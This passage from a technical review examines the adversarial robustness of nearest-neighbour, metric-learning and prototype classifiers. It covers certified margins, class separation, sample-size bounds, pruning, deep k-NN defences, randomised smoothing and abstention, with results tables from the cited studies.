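The sampled margin is not a certificate. It can be too large because the random example of another class may not be the easiest to reach, or too small because the random example of the same class may not be the one that best protects the input. These errors don't affect the reported robustness, because Wang and colleagues computed exact margins for 1-NN after training.

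ARML has no LMNN term and no target margin. Because it uses the margin rather than its square, triplets near the boundary or on the wrong side are still corrected at full strength. However, ARML maximises an average margin with no upper limit on what each input contributes. Yan and colleagues' example of two thin strips showed that the boundary with the largest average margin can misclassify some of the data. This did little visible harm on the six datasets; ARML had the lowest error on unaltered inputs on four of them, counting a tie with NCA on Splice. Sampling only nearby examples may help, because it keeps distant ones from dominating the average.

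### What is easier than in a deep network

Elsayed and colleagues estimate a deep network's margin by dividing a difference in scores by the length of its gradient. For a triplet, if the scores are negative squared distances, −D, their estimate becomes the triplet margin. The gap D(x, x⁻) − D(x, x⁺) has the gradient 2M(x⁺ − x⁻), which doesn't depend on x, so the first-order approximation is exact.

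Adversarial margin maximization and MMA training must run an attack to search for the nearest boundary point. For a triplet, DeepFool would reach the boundary in one step, and the formula already gives that point, which saves a good deal of time. Training on the USPS digits took 146 seconds with ARML, 66 with LMNN and 481 with NCA, all on the same processor. On MNIST, adding the perturbation loss to LMNN raised training time from 370 to 391 seconds.

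Both metric-learning methods also differentiate the numerator and the denominator, whereas Elsayed and colleagues held the denominator constant. Scaling up M to increase the gap therefore does not improve the training objective.

The choice of triplets is still approximate, because a different pair of examples may become the relevant one as the input moves. The quadratic programmes for the exact margin avoid this problem, but Wang and colleagues use them only for evaluation, because they return a number rather than a formula that can be differentiated during training.

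### Why Euclidean distance is hard to beat

With 1-NN, ARML was more robust than Euclidean distance on every dataset at nearly every radius Wang and colleagues tested, but the improvement varied widely. ARML lowered the robust error by 31 points on Splice at radius 0.2, and by 5 points on MNIST and 2 on USPS at radius 1. The reduction on Pendigits at radius 0.2 was 0.3 points, which is too small to be meaningful with 1,000 test inputs.

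The triplet formula suggests a reason. Suppose that x has a neighbour of its own class so close that x⁺ practically coincides with x, and let v be the difference x⁻ − x. The triplet margin is then vᵀMv / (2‖Mv‖₂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, vᵀMv is at most ‖v‖₂‖Mv‖₂, so

triplet margin ≤ ‖v‖₂ / 2

for every choice of M. Euclidean distance attains this limit, because it places the boundary exactly halfway to x⁻. No learned metric can improve on it for such a triplet, and one that stretches the wrong directions will do worse.

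A learned metric can enlarge the margin only when the nearest example of the same class is some distance away, as in the example with the irrelevant coordinate. This is probably common in data like Splice, where the Euclidean nearest neighbour has the wrong label for almost a third of the inputs. On MNIST and Pendigits, where it has the right label about 97% of the time, most of the available margin may already exist before training.

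## Does class separation guarantee robustness on new inputs?

Class separation, the smallest distance between inputs of different classes, makes 1-NN robust on its training set but not on new inputs. A new input also needs a training example of its own class nearby, and ensuring this in high dimensions can require an enormous number of examples. If the classes overlap, 1-NN's margins shrink to zero as the training set grows.

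Let D be the class separation, measured in the same norm that the classifier and the attacker use. A training input is at distance 0 from itself and at least D from every example of another class, so its half-gap is at least D/2. As Hagai and Weiss point out for l2 distance, 1-NN therefore has a robust accuracy of 100% on its training set at radii up to D/2. For a new input whose nearest training example of its own class is a distance s away,

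adversarial margin ≥ (D − s) / 2

The formula guarantees no margin once s reaches D. Suppose class A covers the interval from 0 to 10 on a line and class B covers 12 to 22, so that D = 2. If the only training examples are at 5 and 12, the 1-NN decision boundary is at 8.5, and every class A input between 8.5 and 10 is misclassified. Adding a class A example at 9.5 moves the boundary to 10.75. The input at 10 is then 0.5 from the nearest class A example and has a margin of 0.75, as the formula gives.

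As the number of training examples grows, s tends to zero for almost every new input. Hagai and Weiss conclude that the robust accuracy of 1-NN on new data reaches 100% at radius D/2, but only in the limit of infinitely many examples.

### How many examples are enough?

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a sufficient number. Suppose that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and that some classifier is correct and robust on all inputs at an l-infinity radius δ. Inputs of different classes must then be at least 2δ apart, because otherwise some point would be within δ of both and need two labels. Prach and Lampert prove that 1-NN has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2 if the number of training examples is at least

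37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

where d is the number of coordinates and the brackets mean rounding up.

To see why, we can divide the space into ⌈1/δ⌉^d cells with sides no longer than δ. Every example of another class is at least 2δ from a new input, so any training example in the same cell, being at most δ away, must have the same label. The half-gap is then at least δ/2. The guarantee can therefore fail only if the new input lands in a cell with no training examples. For a cell that receives a share p of the data, the chance that the new input lands there and none of the n training examples does is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than 1/(2.718n). If n is 37 times the number of cells, adding up this bound over all of them gives a chance of failure of at most 1/(37 × 2.718), just under 1%.

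For δ = 0.1, the formula requires 3,700 examples in two dimensions and 370 billion in ten. Fewer are needed if the data occupy only a small share of the cells, since only occupied cells count.

### Separation in image datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity separation of four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The middle columns give the smallest distance from any training or test image to a training image of another class.

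| Data | Training to training | Test to training | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images.

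Every separation is more than twice the usual attack radius. On CIFAR-10, for example, 1-NN with l-infinity distance is robust on its own training set at radius 0.106, more than three times the usual 8/255. But distance from the other classes is not enough to certify a test image, which must also be closer to a training image of its own class. Photographs often are not, as GLVQ's low accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests. It is also impossible to collect enough training images to fill the space, since the formula of Prach and Lampert gives about 4 × 10³⁷⁵ examples for MNIST's separation.

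The measured separation also depends on the sample, since adding images can reduce the minimum distance between classes but never increase it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that the classes might be closer together in unlimited data, but they expect images that would reduce the separation to be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

A perfectly accurate and robust classifier provably exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An input of class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other class. Half the difference between these distances is at least r, so a perturbation smaller than r can't change the prediction.

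This classifier measures distances to everything each class could contain, not to the training examples. In the example on a line, it changes its label at 11, midway between the classes, while 1-NN with training examples at 5 and 12 changes its label at 8.5. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues note that the two classifiers match only with infinite data or if someone already knows the exact extent of each class.

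They conclude that image classifiers need not sacrifice accuracy for robustness, and attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods. Networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES did much better on training images than on test images, both with and without attacks. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES. This points to a generalisation problem that better training can't always solve.

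### When a robust classifier exists but cannot be learned

Prach and Lampert construct problems in which the classes are well separated and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, yet no method can learn a robust one from the data available. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an unknown rule assigns each combination a label of +1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number, such as 0.001.

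The sign of the last coordinate reveals the label, so a linear classifier can be 100% accurate. A robust classifier also exists. It ignores the last coordinate, rounds the others to +1 or −1 and applies the unknown rule. This classifier withstands any l2 change shorter than 1. Inputs with different labels differ in at least one of the first d − 1 coordinates and in the sign of the last, so the class separation is more than 2.

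An attacker can erase the last coordinate with a change of 0.001. The learner must then know the rule that links the other 16 coordinates to the label, but it can learn this only for the combinations in the training data. For any other combination, its guess has a 50% chance of being right. There are 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. Averaged over all possible rules, no network, nearest-neighbour classifier or other learning method can exceed a robust accuracy of 50.8%.

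Real images have a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert found that a classifier can reach good accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images using only directions in which the images hardly vary. A robust classifier can't use these directions because the variation is so small. Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly but did much worse on test images. More training data reliably raised their robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

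### When the classes overlap

All of this assumes that each input has one correct label. In many datasets, inputs with the same measurements can belong to different classes. Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts class 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2, and no classifier makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs.

Suppose η is 0.9 everywhere. The Bayes-optimal classifier always predicts class 1, so it is 90% accurate and no attack can change its prediction. 1-NN predicts class 0 around each of the 10% of training examples that carry that label. As the training set grows, its accuracy approaches 82%, the chance that two independent labels agree. But the nearest class 0 example also gets closer to any given input, so the margins shrink to zero.

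Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that this happens for every fixed k wherever η is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, class 0 wins a three-neighbour vote in about 2.8% of small neighbourhoods, and an 11-neighbour vote in only 0.03%. But as the training set grows, more separate neighbourhoods fit within any given distance of an input, and class 0 eventually wins in one of them, though a larger fixed k delays this.

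The margins survive if k grows quickly enough with the number of training examples, n. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that when k is at least of the order of

√(d n log n)

k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is. With that many neighbours, the share of class 1 labels is close to its expected value in every neighbourhood at once, so there are no pockets where the wrong label wins. High accuracy alone requires much less, since k may grow arbitrarily slowly. Whether robustness really needs the faster growth is an open question, and the rate is impractical for images. For 2,000 images of 784 pixels the expression is about 3,450, more neighbours than there are training images.

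A fixed k is enough where the labels are certain, as it is for separated classes. But the number of examples that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove sufficient is again large. It is about 1.2 billion for 1-NN in two dimensions, with 90% confidence and neighbourhoods that each contain 1% of the data.

### Pruning the training set

Another remedy is to remove the training examples that create these pockets. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri first mark an example as trusted if a large majority of its neighbours share its label and the same is true of every other example within a radius r. They then remove the fewest unmarked examples needed to leave all examples with different labels more than 2r apart, and run 1-NN on the rest. With their settings and 2,000 training examples, the check uses 157 neighbours and requires more than 95% of them to share the example's label.

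They tested the method with attacks on three two-class problems. It beat ordinary 1-NN at every attack radius on a synthetic dataset with two features and on a dataset for predicting the age of abalone from seven measurements. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, it was slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones. This fits the theory, because examples are much sparser in MNIST's 784 dimensions.

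*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* simplifies the idea into adversarial pruning, which removes the fewest examples that leave different classes at least 2r apart, without marking any as trusted. Suppose class A has training examples at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and class B has examples at 1.5, 5 and 6. For r = 0.7, the example at 1.5 is too close to those at 1 and 2. Removing it resolves both conflicts, and the margin of the input at 1 rises from 0.25 to 2.5. But if inputs near 1.5 do belong to class B, 1-NN now misclassifies them.

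With two classes, finding the smallest set of examples to remove is a matching problem that standard algorithms solve quickly. With three or more classes, it is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. The robustness guarantee on the remaining examples holds either way, because it depends only on their separation.

Pruning approximates what the paper calls the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r for a given distribution. This classifier can differ from the Bayes-optimal one even if the labels contain no noise. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only those between 5 and 5.2 belong to class B. The Bayes-optimal classifier is 100% accurate, but at radius 0.5 an attacker can change its prediction for every input between 4.5 and 5.7, so its robust accuracy is 88%. A classifier that always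 predicts class A is 98% accurate at every radius and is r-optimal for r = 0.5.

On nine two-class datasets, adversarial pruning increased the average l-infinity margin of 1-NN by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7. It matched the method of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri on four of the datasets and beat it on the other five. The averages cover only correctly classified inputs, so they don't reflect any accuracy lost through pruning. Adversarial training, a method from deep networks, can be applied to 1-NN by adding attacked copies of the training examples with their original labels. It reduced the average margin on eight of the nine datasets, probably because the copies lie closer to the other class and so reduce the separation.

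*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) reports that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later showed that pruning can make both nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers robustly consistent. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues describe this result as convergence to the highest possible robust accuracy under certain conditions.

### Generalisation bounds based on margins

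The results on 1-NN start from the distribution of the data. A margin-based generalisation bound starts from the training set instead, and limits how much worse a classifier with large training margins can do on new data. Yang, Guo and colleagues derived one for LMNN trained with their perturbation loss. Let n be the number of training examples, p the number of features, τ the target margin, B the largest possible loss, and w the share of all n³ triples of training examples whose triplet margin exceeds τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data differs from the training loss by at most

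w + B(1 − w) + 3B√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

where K = number of classes × (1 + 2/τ)^p

The proof scales every input to length 1 and covers the possible inputs with balls of radius τ. K is an upper limit on the number of balls needed, counted once for each class. If a triplet has a margin larger than τ, replacing its input with another from the same ball can't change which of the two examples is nearer, so the loss changes by at most 1. Larger margins allow larger balls, which makes K smaller. The bound is useful only if there are far more training examples than balls.

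Iris, one of the datasets in their experiments, has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They train on 105 of the flowers (70%). If τ is 0.2, K is 3 × 11⁴ = 43,923, and the last term of the bound is about 72B at 95% confidence. The loss can't exceed B, so the bound is vacuous. Even τ = 1, which equals the length of the input vectors, gives 5.4B. At τ = 0.2, it would take about 548,000 training flowers to bring the last term down to B.

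More data wouldn't remove the other two terms. Together they form a weighted average of 1 and B, so the bound never falls below the smaller of 1 and B. Yang, Guo and colleagues use the bound only to argue that a larger τ should help on data where most margins are already large. The small accuracy gain they measured is better evidence than the bound.

The argument is no stronger for deep networks. The theorem by Xu and Mannor that Yan and colleagues cite for networks also counts the balls needed to cover the input space, and the exponent p in that count is 784 for an MNIST image. The count depends on the input space and the margin, not on how the classifier works, so switching from a network to a learned metric doesn't reduce it. Crammer and colleagues' bound for prototypes doesn't require covering the space and depends on the number of prototypes instead.

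### The best achievable rates

Some of these sample sizes are large because the proofs are loose. A minimax rate avoids this problem because it is the best error that any learning method can guarantee over a class of distributions. Zhang and colleagues derived such rates for two classes under l2 attacks of radius r, assuming that inputs occur everywhere in the unit cube and that η varies smoothly, with an exponent β that is larger for smoother functions.

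They also assume a "margin condition" that the probability of η(x) lying within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α. This margin concerns label noise, not distance in input space, and a large α means that few inputs have nearly random labels. A problem can meet the condition with a large α and still have many inputs close to the decision boundary.

The excess error is the error under attack minus the Bayes-optimal classifier's error without one. If η is equally smooth in every direction and αβ is less than 1, the smallest excess error that a method can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

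n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The first part comes from having limited data. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, it is n^(−1/2) in one dimension and n^(−1/8) in ten, so halving it takes 4 times as much data in one dimension and 256 times as much in ten. The second part comes from the attack and doesn't depend on n. In the worst case it remains even when the distribution is known exactly, because inputs of both classes occur right up to the boundary. It would disappear if the classes were separated by more than 2r, but the assumptions rule that out.

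The example with a thin strip of class B shows where the second part comes from. A classifier that ignores the strip makes errors inside it, while one that recognises the strip is vulnerable to attack at points all around it. The worst distributions contain many regions like this, each just large enough that ignoring it is as bad as recognising it.

A method with the best possible accuracy may not be the most robust. In one dimension, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2), the best excess error under attack is of order n^(−3/8). Methods that also achieve the best rate without an attack can do no better than n^(−1/3) under attack. With a million examples, the second figure is about 1.8 times the first, ignoring constants. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found no inherent trade-off for separated classes, which is consistent with this result because the classes here touch.

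Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Peng and Yang, which shows that in regression (predicting numbers instead of labels), fitting the training data exactly can be suboptimal even when future attacks are small. 1-NN has a similar problem. It fits its training labels exactly, including noisy ones, and its margins vanish when classes overlap.

Their own classifier, ALPHA, smooths over the noise. It divides the space into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box, and chooses the box sizes that give the lowest error under attack on held-out data. They compared it with four other methods on three measurements from the WDBC breast tumour data, with attacks of radius 0 to 0.08. The average error was 6.4% for ALPHA, 6.8% for an adversarially trained network and 7.0% for one trained with TRADES. It was 8.9% for k-NN with adversarial pruning and 9.6% for the pruned 1-NN of Wang,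 Jha and Chaudhuri. Both nearest-neighbour methods were worse at every radius, even though such methods need fewer examples when there are few features.

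## What can be guaranteed for nearest neighbours on deep features?

Many nearest-neighbour systems compare features from a deep network instead of raw pixels. Image retrieval finds the stored images whose features are closest to the query's. Few-shot learning recognises a new class from a handful of labelled examples, often by comparing an input's features with each class's average. Deep metric learning trains the network for such comparisons by pulling examples of the same class together and pushing different classes apart. The half-gap certificate still holds for these systems, but one must divide it by the network's Lipschitz constant, which makes it almost zero for an ordinary network.

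### The composed certificate

Suppose the network has a Lipschitz constant L, so an attacker who moves the input by r moves its features by at most L·r. The 1-NN label can't change until the features have moved by half the distance gap, measured between features. For a correctly classified input,

adversarial margin ≥ feature-space distance gap / (2L)

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) proves this for image retrieval, where a query succeeds if the nearest stored image belongs to its class. A gap of 2 certifies a radius of 1 if L is 1, but only 0.01 if L is 100. Rescaling the features doesn't help, because the gap and L change by the same factor.

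Any other lower bound on the distance to the boundary in feature space can replace the half-gap, including the larger bound from bisectors. The exact margin in input space is harder to compute. Bisectors are flat in feature space, but the inputs the network maps onto them generally form a curved surface, so the quadratic programmes for 1-NN no longer apply.

Many systems also scale each feature vector to length 1, which amounts to comparing angles. This scaling has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. For example, the vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.014 apart before scaling and 1.41 apart after. A certificate for such a system therefore requires a lower bound on the length of the unscaled features.

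### How much can features add?

Training can widen the feature-space gap, but the certificate is at most ‖x − z‖/2 for any network, where z is the example of another class nearest to the input x in input space. This is because z is at most L‖x − z‖ from x in feature space, and the gap can't exceed that distance. With raw inputs, the half-gap is ‖x − z‖/2 minus half the distance from x to the nearest example of its own class. A network can therefore improve on the raw-input half-gap by at most the subtracted term.

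For example, suppose x = (0, 0), with an example of its own class at (3, 0) and one of another class at (0, 4). The half-gap on raw inputs is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. A feature map that keeps only the second coordinate has L = 1 and sends x and the example of its own class to the same point. This raises the certificate to (4 − 0)/2 = 2, the most any feature map could achieve.

In their 2019 work on nearest-neighbour defences, Sitawarin and Wagner tried this on MNIST with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. They kept the Lipschitz constant of the compressing half at 1 and trained the narrowest layer to push different classes apart. The table shows l2 certificates for 1-NN on the features of each layer.

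| Features | Accuracy | Mean certificate | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Narrowest layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Using the deepest features raised accuracy by 0.7 points but cut the certificate by more than half. The layers didn't fully preserve distances, so the classes moved closer together with depth. The certificates are also loose, since an attack on the first-layer version needed an average change of 1.82, about twice the mean certificate.

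### Deep k-NN defences

The first well-known defence of this kind provided no certificate. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) assume that an adversarial example starts close to its own class and moves toward another as successive layers magnify the change. Their method, DkNN, finds the training examples nearest to the input at every layer and predicts the most common label among them. It also counts the neighbours with other labels and compares this count with the counts for a held-out set of ordinary images. If 60 neighbours have other labels, and only 5% of the held-out images have at least as many, the prediction's "credibility" is 5%.

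Papernot and McDaniel reported that adversarial examples from existing attacks had low credibility, and that attacks designed for DkNN often had to change what the image showed. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, soon weakened that conclusion with a stronger attack. They replaced each neighbour's all-or-nothing vote with a smooth function of its distance so that the attack could use gradients. On MNIST, DkNN was 98.8% accurate without an attack. At an l-infinity radius of 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's attack reduced accuracy to 88.9%, and the new attack reduced it to 17.4%.

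Rejecting inputs with a credibility below 10% caught most of these adversarial examples, but 28% passed, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 91%. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, so one that was might get more examples past this check.

Sitawarin and Wagner then proposed a simpler defence, a vote among the 75 nearest neighbours in the features of a single layer. The table shows the average l2 change their attack needed on MNIST. The last column is the largest factor by which the network stretches small changes around an image, averaged over 1,000 images.

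| Features | Accuracy | Mean change needed | Local stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 | 1 |
| Autoencoder | 95.1% | 3.07 | 1.5 |
| Adversarially trained network | 97.3% | 3.04 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary network | 98.7% | 2.11 | 26 |
| Network trained to cluster each class | 99.4% | 1.71 | 38 |

The network trained to cluster each class is the most accurate and the least robust, which resembles LMNN's behaviour on MNIST. It groups the classes well but stretches the input more than the other networks do. But stretch alone doesn't determine the margin. One variant of the autoencoder had a stretch of only 2.1, yet a mean change of 2.09 to the input was enough to change its classification.

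On CIFAR-10, fooling k-NN on adversarially trained features took a mean change of 2.30 to the input, compared with 1.24 for the same network with its usual final layer. With an ordinarily trained network, using k-NN lowered the mean change from 0.21 to 0.14. These comparisons are uncertain because Sitawarin and Wagner used different attacks on k-NN and on the networks, and all four figures are only upper bounds on the average margin.

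A year later, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) showed how far off such figures could be. Their new attack updates its list of neighbours as the input moves and also tries starting from nearby images of other classes. They tested it on 100 MNIST images per model, using five neighbours in the single-layer versions.

| Classifier | Mean change, 2019 attack | Mean change, 2020 attack |
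|---|---|---|
| k-NN on raw pixels | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| k-NN on ordinary features | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| k-NN on adversarially trained features | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| DkNN on adversarially trained features | 2.68 | 2.46 |

Fooling the adversarially trained network on its own took a perturbation of 2.83, larger than for any of the nearest-neighbour versions under the new attack. The apparent benefit of adding k-NN had come from a weak attack, at least on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't repeat the CIFAR-10 test, so the 2.30 reported there may be too high as well. Even the new attack overstates margins. For 1-NN on raw images of 3s and 5s, it needed an average perturbation of 2.75, 11% more than the exact margin of 2.48.

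DkNN's credibility score was somewhat more robust. The new attack needed a mean change of 1.75 to make an ordinary DkNN choose any wrong label, but 3.39 to make it choose one with about 98% of the neighbours supporting it. A change of 3.39 is clearly visible, though Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack might need less.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee even when the network has a large Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The base classifier only has to return a label, so it can be k-NN on deep features.

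Let p be the chance that the base classifier returns class A when the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If an attacker moves the input by r, the noise centres on the new point, so noisy copies ahead of the move become more likely and those behind it less likely, by a factor that depends only on their position along that direction. In the worst case, the base classifier returns A for everything behind some flat boundary, because that region loses the most probability.

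Put the original input at 0 on a line in the direction of the move, with the flat boundary at t. Let Φ(u) be the chance that a standard normal variable is below u. The region behind the boundary has probability p if t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move its probability is Φ((t − r)/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than t. So

certified l2 radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Wu and colleagues credit this radius to Cohen and colleagues (2019). With σ = 0.5, a label predicted 90% of the time has a certified radius of 0.64, and one predicted 99% of the time has a radius of 1.16. The radius is exact for a two-class linear base classifier, because an input at distance m from the boundary has p = Φ(m/σ) and therefore a radius of m for any σ.

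This is also a Lipschitz certificate. Suppose each class has the score σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is now that class's own probability. The argument above, applied in both directions, shows that a move of length r changes a score by at most r. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, like the negative distances behind 1-NN, and half the difference between the top two scores is a certificate. If class A has probability p, no other class can have more than 1 − p, so this half-difference is at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

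The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the base classifier. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the user estimates it by sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 passes through the network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. Even if all 1,950 copies receive the same label, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9965, which limits the radius to 2.69σ. With nearest neighbours, every copy also requires a search through the stored examples.

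Smoothing with σ = 0.5 correctly classified and certified 56.1% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.14. LipNeXt, which has a known Lipschitz constant, certified 41.2% at almost the same radius but needed only one forward pass. The two results come from different architectures.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a test that takes less computation. It uses 50 noisy passes to choose the label and one more to decide whether to approve the prediction. They set its threshold on a small sample of unlabelled images. At the same radius, it approved 56.1% of images, whether or not the predictions were correct, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average, so a particular image may have no protection. Across future inputs, an attack should change the prediction and still have it approved at most 5% of the time.

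### Averaging features instead of votes

RetrievalGuard, by Wu and colleagues, averages the features of the noisy copies and then runs 1-NN on the averages. They argue that smoothing for classifiers doesn't apply directly to retrieval, because the network returns a vector instead of a label. But 1-NN turns that vector into a label, so voting would also work if only the label matters. Averaging has the advantage of producing features that can rank the stored images.

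Suppose no feature vector is longer than B. When the input moves by r, the old and new noise distributions overlap except for a share 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 of their probability. Only this share can change the average, and two feature vectors differ by at most 2B, so

change in the average features ≤ 2B × (2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1) ≤ (B/σ)√(2/π) × r

The averaged features therefore have a known Lipschitz constant, however erratic the network is. Setting the middle expression equal to half the distance gap gives

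certified l2 radius = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + gap/(8B))

For B = 1, σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the Lipschitz constant is 1.6 and the composed certificate is 0.125. The more precise formula gives 0.126. Wu and colleagues stress that the straight-line bound is much looser over longer distances, but this hardly matters for the certificate because the gap can't exceed 2B. The radius is therefore at most 1.35σ, and the precise formula improves it by at most 8%. With voting, only the number of samples limits the radius.

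The average is also only an estimate. For 128 features and B = 1, Wu and colleagues' bound requires about 3,100 noisy copies to bring the error below 0.1 with 99.9% confidence. An error of 0.1 in the query's features can change the gap by 0.2, which is half the gap in the example. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many copies. The number of features matters much less, since 2,048 features would need about 3,900 copies for an error of 0.1.

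### Abstaining when features can jump

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, study the case where L has no useful bound. In their threat model, a small change to the input can move its features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace, such as a line. The attacker doesn't choose the subspace but can pick any point in it.

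Every classifier that must always answer is provably vulnerable, however well the features separate the classes. In a ball in feature space so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre, at least one class fills no more than half the volume. If an attacker moves an input of that class in a random direction, the probability that it enters another class's region at some distance is at least about one half.

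A classifier that can abstain avoids this problem. Balcan and colleagues use 1-NN but return "don't know" if the nearest stored example is further away than a threshold τ. An attacker must now land within τ of an example of another class. Let r be the distance from the input's features to the nearest such example, m the number of stored examples and n the number of features. For a random line, and τ well below r,

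chance of a successful attack ≤ m(τ/r)^(n−1)

The line must point into a narrow cone around one of the stored examples, and such cones take up very little of a high-dimensional space. With τ/r = 1/2, the chance of this is at most 1/4 per stored example in three dimensions. In 512 dimensions, it is at most about 10⁻¹⁴⁹ for 50,000 examples combined.

The classifier must also answer on most unaltered inputs, so it needs stored examples close to them. Suppose the features form 100 equally common clusters, each of which fits in a ball of radius τ/2. Then 760 random examples are enough to include at least one from every cluster with 95% probability, and when they do, 1-NN never abstains on an unaltered input.

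Balcan and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 512 features from a network trained to give images of the same class similar features. The attacker could move each image's features along one random line. The errors in the table don't include abstentions.

| Classifier | Error, no attack | Error under attack | Abstentions, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.6% | 100% | – |
| 1-NN, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
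| 1-NN, τ = 2, after pruning | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 1-NN, τ = 3, after pruning | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The linear classifier always fails because a random line almost always crosses a hyperplane. The 33.4% for 1-NN is far above what the formula gives for well-separated classes, probably because some images have examples of another class within or just beyond τ. Pruning, which removes stored examples closer than τ to another class, eliminates most of these errors. It works less well when the network learns without labels. With such a network and τ = 2, the error under attack is 3.1%, but the classifier abstains on half of the unaltered images.

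The 4.8% error under attack doesn't count abstentions, which an attacker can still force by moving the features far from all the stored examples, so robust accuracy can be below 95.2%. Forced abstentions may be acceptable if a person reviews the rejected inputs, but not if the system has to answer. The result gives no radius in input space, so it doesn't certify the adversarial margin.

The most doubtful assumption is that the directions are random. Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction, and they show that the guarantee degrades gradually if some subspaces are moderately more likely than others. But the attacks on DkNN are designed to pull an input's features toward stored examples of another class. If small input changes can move the features freely in those directions, the attacker can land within τ of one of these examples, and abstention offers no protection.

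## Are nearest-neighbour classifiers more robust than deep networks in practice?

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not more robust than deep networks on photographs. Robust networks classify far more CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack than 1-NN or prototypes on raw pixels do, mainly because the distance-based classifiers get most photographs wrong even without an attack. On MNIST, prototypes trained for robustness have matched or beaten certified networks against l2 attacks, but networks are well ahead against l-infinity attacks. Hagai and Weiss judged 1-NN much more favourably, but at least one of their main figures can't be right.

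### 1-NN against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss built 135 two-class problems by taking every pair of classes within each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On each problem, they compared 1-NN, using l2 distance between raw pixels, with a ResNet-18 trained in several ways. For the "best" version of TRADES on CIFAR-10, they tried 600 combinations of settings per problem and kept the one with the highest l-infinity robust accuracy.

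The l-infinity radius for CIFAR-10 was the usual 8/255. The l2 radius was 1.74, the length of a change that moves each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255. The table shows average results on test images from the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | l2, radius 1.74 | l-infinity, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.1% | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary network | 86.0% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
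| Ordinary network, stopped early | 74.3% | 36.0% | 53.2% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 14.1% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, best settings | 92.7% | 27.9% | 73.4% |
| TRADES, trained on both attacks | 94.4% | 28.6% | 72.6% |
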